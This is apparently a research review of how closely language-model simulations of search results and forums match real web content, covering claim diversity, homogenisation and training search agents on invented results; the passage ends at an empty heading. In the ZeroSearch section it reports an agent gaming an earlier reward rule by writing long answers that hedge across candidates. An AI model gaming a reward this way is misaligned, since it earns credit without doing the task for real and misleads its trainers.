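A simulated results page can list the wrong websites and still contain much of the information on the right ones. To find out how much, a researcher has to compare the claims on the pages instead of their web addresses. In the largest study of this kind, *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) compared answers from 27 language models with the web pages Google returned on the same 155 topics.

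The models gave direct answers and weren't told to imitate a search engine, so the study doesn't measure how closely simulated results match real ones. A simulation draws on the same knowledge as a direct answer, so both will usually omit a claim the model never learned. But a model may know claims that it leaves out of an essay, and telling it to write 40 web pages by 40 different authors might bring some of them out. It might also lead the model to invent more claims. The gap could be smaller or larger for simulated results than for the answers in this study.

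### Splitting text into claims

The topics were 30 general subjects, such as censorship and renewable energy, and 125 others, mostly people and events from 12 countries. Each model received the same 200 requests about every topic, such as a request for an essay, with wording based on real users' prompts. It answered them from memory and again with passages from the top 20 search results. For comparison, the researchers searched Google for each topic's name on 1 January 2026 and collected up to 40 pages.

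Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, split the text into single claims about the topic, three sentences at a time. The models' 1.7 million answers yielded 70 million claims. Software then grouped claims that meant the same thing, putting two together only if each followed from the other.

This rule is stricter than checking whether two sentences are similar. In an example from the paper, one sentence calls Claude Shannon the father of information theory and another denies it, yet their cosine similarity is 0.94. But the stricter rule misses some matches, which makes the text look more varied than it is. About 14% of the leftover claims that the researchers checked belonged in an existing group.

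### Measuring diversity

Counting the groups would give a claim that appears once the same weight as one that appears in every answer. Wright and colleagues instead used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat:

D = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

Here p_i is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If a model makes four claims equally often, each share is 0.25, the sum is ln 4, or about 1.39, and D is 4. If one claim has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the sum is 0.25 + 3 × 0.23, or about 0.94, and D is about 2.6. The model still makes four different claims, but its output is only as varied as about 2.6 equally frequent claims.

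The result also depends on how thoroughly someone has sampled the text. A thousand trees would probably include every species in a pine plantation but miss many in a rainforest, so comparing samples of equal size would make the rainforest look less special than it is. In the same way, a thousand claims might exhaust a repetitive model while leaving much of the web unseen. The researchers therefore estimated how complete each sample was:

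completeness = 1 − (f₁ / n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Here n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ is the number of groups that appear once, and f₂ is the number that appear twice. If a sample has 100 claims, with 20 groups appearing once and 10 appearing twice, its completeness is about 80%, so the next claim would have roughly a one in five chance of being new.

For each topic, the researchers removed claims at random from the more complete samples until they were only as complete as the least complete sample from any model. Many of the search samples were already less complete than that, so the researchers removed nothing from them. More pages would have added more new claims, so the score for search is a minimum.

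### Every model was less diverse than search

Search averaged at least 3,110, and the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621. Most models were much further behind, as the researchers' statistical estimates for a typical model show:

| Source of the claims | Estimated diversity |
|---|---|
| Model answering from memory | 940 |
| Model with retrieval | 1,596 |
| Google results | 3,111 |

The first row is the most relevant to a simulation, which has no retrieval. Its figure is less than a third of the figure for search. However, the estimate includes old models such as Llama 2. Newer models were generally more diverse than older ones, except in the Qwen family, and GPT-5 and Gemma 3 improved the most over their predecessors. The newest model in the study came out in August 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

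Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, those with up to 8 billion parameters scored about 220 higher on diversity, and those with 27 billion or more scored about 190 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text, which narrows what they write about a topic. Mistakes may also explain part of the difference, because the diversity score includes false claims as well as true ones. A small model that gives a different wrong date in every answer therefore scores higher.

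Diversity also doesn't measure coverage, since a model could score 3,110 without making any claim that appears in the search results. If all claims were equally common and everything GPT-5 wrote also appeared on the pages Google found, its coverage would be 2,621 / 3,110, or 84%. Each GPT-5 claim missing from those pages would lower that figure. The study doesn't report the overlap.

### How much do chatbots and search results overlap?

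*ChatGPT vs Google for Queries Related to Dementia and Other Cognitive Decline* (Hristidis et al., 2023) compared the two services' answers to 60 questions asked in March 2023. Half the questions asked for facts about Alzheimer's disease, and half were about finding, choosing or paying for care. Three experts rated the similarity of the two answers as low for 31 questions (51.6%), medium for 16 and high for 13.

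The study used only Google's answer box or, if there wasn't one, the title and snippet of the top result. ChatGPT's answer may have matched something further down the page. The published figures are also inconsistent, because the breakdown by question type contains 24 low ratings instead of 31. The comparison is useful mainly as history, since ChatGPT could not search the web at the time.

Most later studies test chatbots that can search. They show what a model leaves out even when it can read real pages, and a simulation that can't read them has no obvious way to leave out less.

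Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries through ordinary Google search, Google's AI Overviews (the written summaries above the results) and Gemini 2.5 Flash with search turned on. They compared the pages that each one listed using Jaccard similarity:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index (J) is the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of nine pages that share three have 15 different pages between them, so J is 3/15, or 0.2. J averaged 0.18 between Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews, and 0.16 between Google's ordinary results and Gemini. The lists had about nine pages each, so an AI Overview typically cited fewer than three of the pages in the ordinary results.

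In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) repeated their Google searches after about two months and found a similarity of 0.45 between the old and new results. Results from Google and its AI products, compared at the same time, were far less similar.

However, different pages can contain the same information. Kirsten and colleagues also used software to list the main concepts for each of 4,706 queries and check which ones appeared in each service's output. On average, Google's results covered 78% of the concepts and the five AI services covered 71–78%, so their breadth was similar. But each AI service shared only 60–68% of the concepts with Google.

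This result seems to conflict with the large gap that Wright and colleagues found, but that may be because Kirsten and colleagues counted concepts, while Wright and colleagues counted claims. A sentence saying that a medicine has side effects may be enough to cover a concept, while a page describing 12 side effects contains at least 12 claims. Kirsten and colleagues also used only the titles and snippets of Google's top ten results, while Wright and colleagues used the text of up to 40 pages. A model may therefore cover the main topics of a subject about as well as a results page does, but leave out much of the detail a reader would find by opening the pages.

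### What do models leave out?

#### Recent events

Wright and colleagues chose only events that happened before the earliest training cutoff of any model they tested, so out-of-date knowledge can't explain the gap they found. The gap would probably be wider for news.

Kirsten and colleagues tested this with the top 100 search trends on 15 September 2025. A version of GPT-4o that always searched the web covered 72% of the concepts, and Google's results covered 67%. When searching was optional, GPT-4o covered 51%. Its answer to a question about how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died was that he was alive. A simulated results page could contain the same error about any event after the model's training cutoff.

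Models also tend to leave out the dates that would help a reader spot old information. In the dementia study, 19 of Google's 60 answers had a date within the previous five years, compared with one of ChatGPT's.

#### Places and languages

Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local languages of eight countries. For five countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones. The difference was not significant for the other three. The researchers asked their questions in English, so the result may not hold for questions in Korean or Portuguese.

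Retrieval helped more with topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than with topics from other countries. The gain was strongly correlated (0.73) with how diverse the search results were for each country's topics. The researchers searched from the United States, so the model may not have received pages that local users would see.

Forums also contain local knowledge, which a system can lose even when it has access to every thread. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied Reddit Answers, which retrieves and summarises Reddit posts. They wrote 10,000 questions based on real posts from 20 communities and asked each question three times. For questions from ten smaller communities, such as r/PersonalFinanceNZ and r/MentalHealthUK, about two-thirds of the posts it retrieved came from larger communities. Someone asking about savings in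 New Zealand could get advice meant for another country.

Posts from those other communities usually weren't a better match. In a sample of 589 questions, the post each question came from had an average similarity of 0.79 to the question, compared with 0.60 for the posts that Reddit Answers retrieved. For 79% of the questions, no retrieved post matched more closely than the original.

#### Rare claims

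*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have memorised more than one version of an obscure fact. The researchers searched web pages that developers' quality filters normally discard and found 1,094 cases where sources disagree. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. They kept a case only if other public sources supported both versions, then asked 32 models about these cases without retrieval.

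The best model, Kimi K3, gave both versions for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%, so it rarely missed both. Whether a model recalled both depended most on how many pages in the researchers' collection supported the less common version. On average, the models gave both versions least often for questions about consumer products (6.2%) and government and civic affairs (12.0%). For 206 questions, no model gave both.

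Larger models did much better on this test. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of questions with both versions rose from 1.7% for the smallest model to 32.3% for the largest. This is consistent with the finding that larger models write less varied answers, because a model can give a rare fact when asked about it directly and still omit it from an essay on the whole subject. The results suggest that larger models are better for simulation if the researcher asks for specific details.

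*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reports a more extreme example of narrow recall. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, leading models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list of physicists and chose Einstein most often. A hundred requests were unlikely to cover the whole list, but the concentration on a few names would also distort a simulated forum where 100 users discuss their favourite physicist.

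Researchers disagree about whether AI search also links less often to obscure websites. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, collected 2.8 million results from 243 countries and found that AI Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most visited sites, and less often to little-visited ones, than ordinary results did. Grossman and colleagues found instead that ordinary Google search favoured popular sites. In the 2025 comparison of search services, 89% of the sites in Google's results were among the million most visited, compared with 81–86% for the AI services. The studies used different queries, locations and dates, which may explain the disagreement.

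*Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared queries about 108 popular and 108 niche subjects. For the niche subjects, AI services relied on a small, shared set of sources, which was no closer to Google's choices than their sources for the popular ones. A researcher who checks one AI service against another may therefore mistake their agreement for good coverage.

#### Minority views and personal experience

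A results page can show disagreement by listing sources that give different answers. Kirsten and colleagues tested this with questions such as whether it is rare for K-pop songs to have titles entirely in Korean. Google's top ten results all gave the same kind of answer (yes, no or mixed) for only 16% of the questions. The AI services gave one reply per question, and only 26% of those replies were mixed. On most questions, someone who read only the AI reply would not learn that the sources disagreed.

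Aral and colleagues likewise found less variety in AI Overviews than in ordinary results in every category of query. The uniform style of AI writing could have caused part of this difference. To check, they had one model paraphrase a quarter of both kinds of result to make their style similar, and the difference remained.

The views a model leaves out often appear on forums. For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 queries. Reddit appeared in Google's results for 42% of them, Facebook for 36% and Quora for 24%. GPT-4o mini with web search took only 0.1% of its citations from social platforms, and cited encyclopaedias and news sites more often. Someone using its answers to study what the public reads about a subject would miss a large source of personal accounts.

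Reddit Answers draws on forums, but Goyal and colleagues found that it loses some of the personal experience in them in two steps. First, it tends to select comments that are already prominent and that reply directly to the original post. Comments in formal or instructive language are also more likely to be selected than comments about the writer's own experience. Then, when it combines the selected comments into an answer, words such as "I" and "my" become much less common, so an account of what happened to one person can end up looking like general advice.

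#### Commercial pages

Product searches had the lowest overlap of any query type in Grossman and colleagues' study. For strings of keywords typical of online shopping, such as "star lamp projector galaxy", the similarity between Google's results and AI Overviews was only 0.08.

One reason may be that AI services draw more on reviews than on shops and manufacturers. According to *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), Google's results for software queries gave more space to software vendors, while AI search favoured independent reviews. In the dementia study, many of Google's answers about care came from businesses that provide it or refer people to it. ChatGPT's answers didn't name any sources, and the raters considered every answer objective.

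A simulation that omits companies that profit from people's choice of dementia care will greatly underestimate how often people looking for care encounter such companies.

### Is the missing material worth having?

Finding more claims is not necessarily better, because web pages contain errors, rumours and irrelevant material, all of which raise Hill-Shannon diversity. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither truth nor relevance. Their software did keep only claims about the topic, which should have removed most menus and advertisements, but it counted false claims the same as true ones.

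Other studies partly support this objection. When Kirsten and colleagues replaced Google's snippets with full web pages, they found more of the concepts but also more material that had little to do with the query. The dementia experts rated 58 of ChatGPT's 60 answers as highly relevant, compared with 36 of Google's. Some of the rare accounts that models leave out may be mistakes repeated on several websites, and a second date for Mother Teresa's birthday is of little use to a reader if it is wrong.

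How much a model's omissions matter depends on what the search is for. A researcher studying which false claims people encounter about a vaccine needs those claims, but someone looking for medical advice doesn't. To find out how much of the omitted material is noise, people would have to sample the claims that appear only in the search results and judge whether each is true and relevant. Wright and colleagues have released their data, so another team could do this without repeating the whole experiment.

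## Why do simulated answers come out generic and alike?

Models leave out rare claims partly because they keep repeating common ones. This makes their outputs resemble one another more than human texts on the same subject do, an effect called homogenisation. It has several possible causes, and a better prompt can correct some more easily than others.

### Favouring the most probable answer

Simulated answers come out alike when the model gives the common answers more often than people do. Using one model in place of many people wouldn't cause this by itself. If the model had learned how common each opinion was and drew answers in those proportions, ten simulated answers would vary about as much as answers from ten people picked at random.

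The table gives an invented example in which somebody asks delivery drivers on a forum whether the work is worth it. It compares the split of the drivers' opinions with the split from a model that favours typical answers. The model's figures are the drivers' shares, cubed and then rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Opinion | Drivers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| It's flexible but insecure | 40% | 67% |
| It isn't worth it after costs | 30% | 28% |
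| It's fine as a second job | 15% | 4% |
| It's the best job I've had | 10% | 1% |
| The app banned me without a reason | 5% | 0.1% |

Ten drivers would express 3.8 different opinions on average, while ten answers from the model would contain only 2.4. A prompt that asks for the "typical" or "top" answer may reduce the variety further, until all ten answers are "flexible but insecure".

Real models also favor a few answers on simple requests. According to *training language models for controlled stochasticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. Four cities make up 75% of Gemma 3's answers when it is asked for a city.

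A model can also get the average right but vary too little. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human guesses, 33, 50 and 66, but gave the rarer ones much less often than people did.

They blame training models to predict text, which they argue rewards mainstream expressions and suppresses marginal ones. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) argue nearly the opposite in *SIMBENCH*. In this training, the penalty for each piece of text is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the model gives posts from banned drivers their true share of 5%, the penalty for each one is 3.0. If it gives them 0.13%, as in the table, the penalty is 6.6. The average penalty across all the posts is lowest when the model's proportions match the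 real ones.

The second argument is stronger, at least for base models. They may still learn rare opinions poorly, because the training data contains few examples, but the training doesn't reward them for leaving those opinions out. Most of the narrowing toward common answers probably happens after this training.

### Training on what people like

Developers tune chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters found the more typical answer more helpful, with typicality measured by the probability a base model gives the answer. The strength of this preference, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

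This preference can narrow a model's output even if the training works perfectly. Developers usually limit how far tuning can move a model from its base version. Among equally good answers, the tuned model's probabilities are then:

p_tuned ∝ p_base^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here β is the strength of the limit. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, then γ is 3, which turns the drivers' column in the table into the model's. This is like lowering the temperature, but for whole answers instead of single tokens.

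Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of narrowing in book reviews. They took ten Goodreads reviews of each of 742 books and had models write up to ten reviews of each book. Software labelled each review positive (1) or negative (0), and the researchers counted the books whose reviews averaged above 0.95.

| Source of the reviews | Books with an average above 0.95 |
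|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, tuned on example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 chat, tuned on human preferences | 82.1% |

The base model's reviews were about as positive as the real ones, but those from both tuned versions were far more positive. Every review from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was positive, so a researcher would learn very little from them about what readers disliked about a book.

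Other evidence suggests that preference training has a smaller effect. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared five pairs of small models, where one model in each pair had extra training on human or AI preferences. They simulated 150 people with each model and asked each "person" twice which colour they associated with a word, for 199 words. In a varied population, people differ from one another more than they differ from themselves, so the researchers measured:

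d = (1/S) Σ_s |E_self(s) − E_others(s)| / √2

S is the number of people, E_self is the distance between a person's two colours, and E_others is the average distance between different people's colours. If someone's two colours for "fame" are 10 apart and different people's are 30 apart on average, that person contributes (30 − 10)/√2, or about 14.

Real people averaged 15.82, and no model scored that high. Preference training lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, which is small on this scale. In a second task, the models judged which of two animals, or which of two politicians, was more like a third. People's answers suggest that they differ from one another more in how they think about politicians than in how they think about animals, but the models' answers generally didn't show this pattern.

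Tuning can also make a simulation better. Hu and colleagues' benchmark, SimBench, tests whether 45 models can predict how a group of people will split over a multiple-choice question, using 20 sets of surveys and experiments. In simplified form, the score is:

score = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

TV is the total variation distance used in the Quora comparison, P is the real split, Q is the predicted split and U is an even split. If people split 75–25, a model that predicts 90–10 scores 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8.

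Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew. Above a normalised entropy of about 0.8, tuning made the predictions worse. Normalised entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when answers are evenly split, and 0.8 on a yes-or-no question is roughly a 75–25 split.

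Tuning helped more than it hurt. The researchers estimate that it added 6.5 points directly, probably because tuned models follow the task better, and took away 1.7 by narrowing their predictions. However, the tuned models stated their predictions as percentages, and a chatbot that correctly predicts that 25% of people disagree may still express the majority view in every post it writes.

It is also unclear how much of the narrowing comes from raters' tastes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety in answers from Olmo 3, an open model, after each stage of training. One version, which learned mainly from the worked answers of two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning before preference training and only another 4% during it. A version that also learned from a wider range of sources lost 38% before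 preference training and another 23% during it. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety, so the choice of example answers can matter as much as the ratings.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a programming task and 83% on a test of following instructions. Most users are glad to lose these mistakes, but a faithful simulation of a forum has to include them.

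This narrowing is easy to miss because the wording can stay varied. Olmo's stories used a wider range of phrases after training, but their variety in meaning fell by more than half. A researcher who only checks simulated posts for repeated phrases may not notice that they all say much the same thing.

### The assistant's manner

A chatbot told to be someone else may still be balanced, polite and explanatory. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran also asked for each book review "as if you are" one of ten named people. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this lowered the share of books with an average above 0.95 only from 100% to about 98%.

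SimBench offers similar evidence. It included questionnaires about conspiracy theories and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others), and people who hold such views sound least like a helpful assistant. Even the best models predicted the answers very badly, often doing worse than if they had assumed an even split among the options.

But a polite manner can't explain every failure. The models were also poor at predicting which jokes people would find funny, perhaps because that is hard to know. The manner is also easier to change in some models than in others. Asking Llama 2 chat to write as a named person cut its share of very positive books from 82% to 58%. Removing the manner can create new errors, such as the misplaced hostility in the Voat simulation.

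### No experiences to report

A driver who writes that an app banned them is reporting something that happened, but a model has never driven for an app, so it has to invent a story or write about drivers in general. If ten drivers say what they spend on fuel, the figures differ because their vehicles and cities differ. A model can produce ten believable figures, but nobody can use them to estimate what drivers spend.

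The colour study suggests that a lack of experience could also make models' answers alike. People gave a wide range of colours for abstract words such as "optimism" and "fame", while the models gave only a few, including gold for "fame" and green for "jealousy". Murthy and colleagues suggest that models rely on words that often appear together in text, while people may have associations they rarely write down. Yet some models gave a wider range of colours for "skin" than people did, who mostly chose lighter tones.

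A more serious objection is that base models also lack personal experience, but their stories can be very varied. By one measure, 16 stories from the Olmo base model were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 after tuning. Missing experience is therefore a better explanation for why a simulated account is unreliable as evidence than for why ten accounts are alike. It may still make tuned models' accounts more alike, if those models avoid inventing personal stories and give general advice instead.

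### Who answers, and what rises to the top

Forum answers aren't a random sample of opinions, because people choose whether to post, readers vote, and the site ranks the answers. In the invented example, 5% of drivers have been banned. If they are four times as likely to post as other drivers, they will write roughly 17% of the answers. If readers vote for dramatic stories, a banned driver's answer may come first.

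To reproduce this page, a model needs information about what drivers think, which of them will post and how readers will vote. The prompt "Act as Quora" provides none of this. The model may have learned some of it from forum threads, since every post in them comes from someone who chose to write it. But it has no votes to count for the simulated answers, because nobody has voted on them.

This cause has the least direct evidence. SimBench and the colour study compare models with people who took part in surveys or experiments, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can predict who posts on a forum. Selection can also make real results more alike. If voters favour one opinion, the top ten answers may all express it, and a varied simulation would then be less accurate than a repetitive one.

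### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that homogenisation may not come only from the habits of one model, so having several models play different people may not help much. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, collected 50 responses to each request from every model, and compared the responses by cosine similarity.

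In 79% of the sets of 50 responses, the average similarity was above 0.8. Responses from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

These scores are higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses, but most of those random pairs answer different requests. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* paired responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

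In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of the pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

Neither study shows how alike people's answers would be, and people might also often choose the river, a very old metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but left them out because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. Models' answers may also be becoming less alike, since Wright and colleagues found that newer models generally make more varied claims than older ones.

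### Can a researcher restore the variety?

#### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks the model for five answers and the probability of each. The prompt can ask for answers from the full range or only for those with a probability below 10%. Asking for one joke tends to produce the most typical joke, while asking for several with their probabilities should produce something closer to the range the model learned before tuning.

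In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. It also helped when models played someone being urged to donate money. They gave amounts closer to those real people gave, and they resisted or changed their minds more often. More capable models benefited more. But quality drops if the prompt asks for too many answers at once.

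The probabilities themselves may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers in one list. With up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the possible answers when it gave probabilities and 92.4% when it didn't. GPT-4o covered less with probabilities (87.2%) than without them (92.8%).

A plain list also doesn't show how common each answer is, because it usually gives each one once. This fits the Warsaw comparison, where the model covered the subject more evenly than the students did. Stating a probability for each answer could correct this if the probabilities were accurate. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the names of US states, the average stated probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. But a researcher simulating a forum needs the proportions on that forum, which may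 be quite different.

#### Varied personas

Researchers often give a model a different persona for each simulated person, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio. In the colour study, these personas increased variety less than irrelevant sentences from Wikipedia did, even when the words in those sentences were scrambled. Scrambled sentences don't describe kinds of people, so the extra variety can't have come from a better imitation of human differences.

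The similarity task showed the same problem. The simulated people agreed with one another no more often than real people do, but their answers varied almost at random. Unlike real people, they rarely formed groups with a shared way of thinking.

A persona can also change the style more than the ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to be a poet known for startling images, the pooled responses became almost three times as varied by one measure. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

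Personas also reduce accuracy. On SimBench, the five best models all predicted worse when they had to answer for a specific group instead of the general population. Scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were and by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. The researchers had chosen questions on which groups differ widely, so the drop may be smaller on other questions.

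#### Higher temperature

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to make the answers more varied, but much of the text becomes unreadable before the variety reaches human levels. At a temperature of 1, almost all of Llama 2 chat's book reviews were readable. At 1.5, with no limit on unlikely words, only 51% were, or 39% when the model was also playing a named person. Even then, the reviews were more uniformly positive than the real ones.

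Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2 and used a setting called min-p to drop the least likely words. This produced fewer near-identical responses, but 81% of pairs still scored above 0.7 for similarity. A higher temperature can change many words in an answer without changing the opinion.

#### Variety is not accuracy

Many researchers don't check whether their simulated people vary as much as real ones. Wu, Peng and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that 14 compared their results with human data. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and most of those nine found that the simulated people varied too little.

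Checking only the amount of variety isn't enough either. Suppose a researcher corrects the repetitive model in the drivers' example by having it express all five opinions equally often. Its answers are now more varied than the real drivers' answers, but its total variation distance from them rises from 0.27 to 0.30, because 20% of its answers now say that the app banned the driver, when the true figure is 5%.

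## Why can software agents learn to search from invented results?

A software agent can learn to search by practising with another language model that simulates the search engine, even if many of the pages are false. The agent is learning to write queries, pick out what matters in the results and decide when it has enough to answer. Inaccurate results are still no use to a researcher who wants to know what a search engine lists.

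Developers usually use reinforcement learning to teach agents to search. The agent attempts each question several times, software rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer, and training makes the choices in those attempts more likely. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one 12-hour training run needs about 64,000 searches. Google results for that many queries would cost about $587 from a commercial service, while processor time for the paper's largest simulator would cost $71.

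### How ZeroSearch works

ZeroSearch, which Sun and colleagues developed at Alibaba, has four steps:

1. A language model answers questions with the help of a real search engine, and the researchers keep its queries and the documents that came back.
2. A model judges whether each document contains enough information to answer the query. It labels the document "useful" if so and "noisy" if not.
3. The researchers fine-tune a simulator on these examples. A word in its prompt tells it which kind of document to write.
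4. The agent practises with the simulator, and the share of noisy documents rises as training goes on.

The simulator's prompt describes it as Google and requests five documents of about 30 words each. The prompt also includes the agent's question and the correct answer, so the simulator doesn't have to come up with the answer itself. If the question is who came second in a race, it only has to write a believable passage around the name in the prompt.

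The reward depends on how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one:

reward = 2 × IN / (PN + RN)

IN is the number of shared words, PN is the number of words in the agent's answer, and RN is the number in the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Tom Dumoulin", the agent scores 1 for answering "Tom Dumoulin" but only 4/7, or about 0.57, for "Tom Dumoulin or Geraint Thomas". Sun and colleagues chose this formula because, under an earlier rule, the agent learned to write long answers that were more likely to include the right one. The score doesn't depend on whether the documents were true.

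A second formula sets the probability of noisy documents at each step:

p_i = p_s + (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1) × (p_e − p_s)

Here i is the current step, m is the total number of steps, p_s and p_e are the probabilities at the start and end, and b is 4. For an agent with 7 billion parameters, the probability rises from 0 to 0.75. Halfway through training, 4^0.5 is 2, so the fraction is 1/3 and the probability is only 0.25. This slow early increase gives the agent time to learn the basics before the results get much worse.

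### How well did the agents use real Google search?

Sun and colleagues tested the trained agents with real Google search on seven question sets. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers from a 3-billion-parameter agent, depending on what it had practised with.

| Search engine during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 8.82 |
| Prompted simulator, 3B | 29.44 |
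| Prompted simulator, 14B | 31.50 |
| Google | 32.81 |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7B | 33.53 |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 14B | 34.47 |

Even the 14B simulator that was prompted but not fine-tuned on real results produced about 95% of the improvement that Google did. Some of that improvement had little to do with search, because the untrained agent often failed to follow the instructions for searching and answering, and almost any practice could teach it to follow them. Another version of the agent, trained to reason from memory without searching, scored 18.54.

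The remaining improvement comes from learning to use a name from one search to write the next query, a skill that doesn't depend on particular facts. In one session, an agent had to find out where Clara Novello's father was born. The first search didn't give the answer, but one result named her father, Vincent Novello. The agent then searched for his birthplace and found London. Training on invented pages can reward the same skill.

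The lead over Google is less secure, because it is only 1.66 points and changing the reinforcement learning algorithm lowered the ZeroSearch score by as much as 1.8. Fixing the probability of noisy documents at 0.5 lowered the score to 32.59, slightly below the score after training on Google. The way the simulator controlled noise therefore accounts for this agent's lead.

Sun and colleagues credit the gradual rise in difficulty, but their test doesn't isolate its effect. For this agent, the probability of noise normally rose from 0 to only 0.25, so the fixed-noise run had at least twice as much at every step. The extra noise, rather than its constant level, may explain why the agent did worse. A Llama agent trained with fixed noise still beat its Google-trained counterpart, by 34.84 to 34.21.

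Later tests don't show a consistent advantage for ZeroSearch. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Search-R1, which trains agents on searches of a stored copy of Wikipedia. When both kinds of agent had to search Wikipedia, the 3B ZeroSearch agent scored 32.66 and the 3B Search-R1 agent scored 32.89. Among the 7B agents, the choice of training algorithm made far more difference than whether the documents were real. ZeroSearch scored 39.87, while Search-R1 scored 39.70 with one algorithm and 52.63 with another.

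*SSRL* reports that with Llama 3.1 8B, ZeroSearch scored 27.9 to Search-R1's 40.4 when training started from the base model, but led 41.5 to 37.1 when it started from the instruction-tuned model. Practice on simulated results can work, but how well it works depends on the agent.

### Why invent the facts as well?

ZeroSearch uses real questions, so an agent can sometimes earn the reward by answering from memory and ignoring the search results. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* avoids this by asking about fictional worlds. The agent can't already know facts about these worlds, so it has to search for them.

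The team's other reason is that a simulator imitating the real web may produce believable falsehoods, which the agent could later treat as true. An agent is less likely to mistake facts about an obviously fictional world for real ones.

The team's software built 1,000 such worlds. For each one, it collected real documents on a subject, designed a database with a similar structure and filled it with 300–500 rows of invented facts. It then took answers from the database and wrote questions to fit them. One world includes a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands but invented phone models. Another might start from the premise that 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030. When the agent searches, the simulator writes news articles and population records that agree with it.

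The agent in ZeroSearch probably runs little risk of learning falsehoods, because the words in the documents are excluded from training and the agent is adjusted only for what it writes itself. The fictional worlds don't remove the danger completely, since an agent might still pick up a false belief about a real smartphone brand. The Qwen team argues from the design of the worlds that they reduce this danger, but doesn't measure the effect.

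There is better evidence that fictional training discourages answering from memory. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) trained some agents on fictional people and others on real questions with Wikipedia as the source. It then tested the agents on the same questions twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. A large gap between the two scores suggests that an agent relies on memory.

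A 3B Qwen agent started with a gap of 8 percentage points. Training on real questions widened this to 11 points, while fictional training reduced it to zero. Fictional training also removed the gap for a 7B Qwen agent, but it changed the gap by less than 2 points for a Llama agent and a Phi agent.

### Did fictional worlds beat live search?

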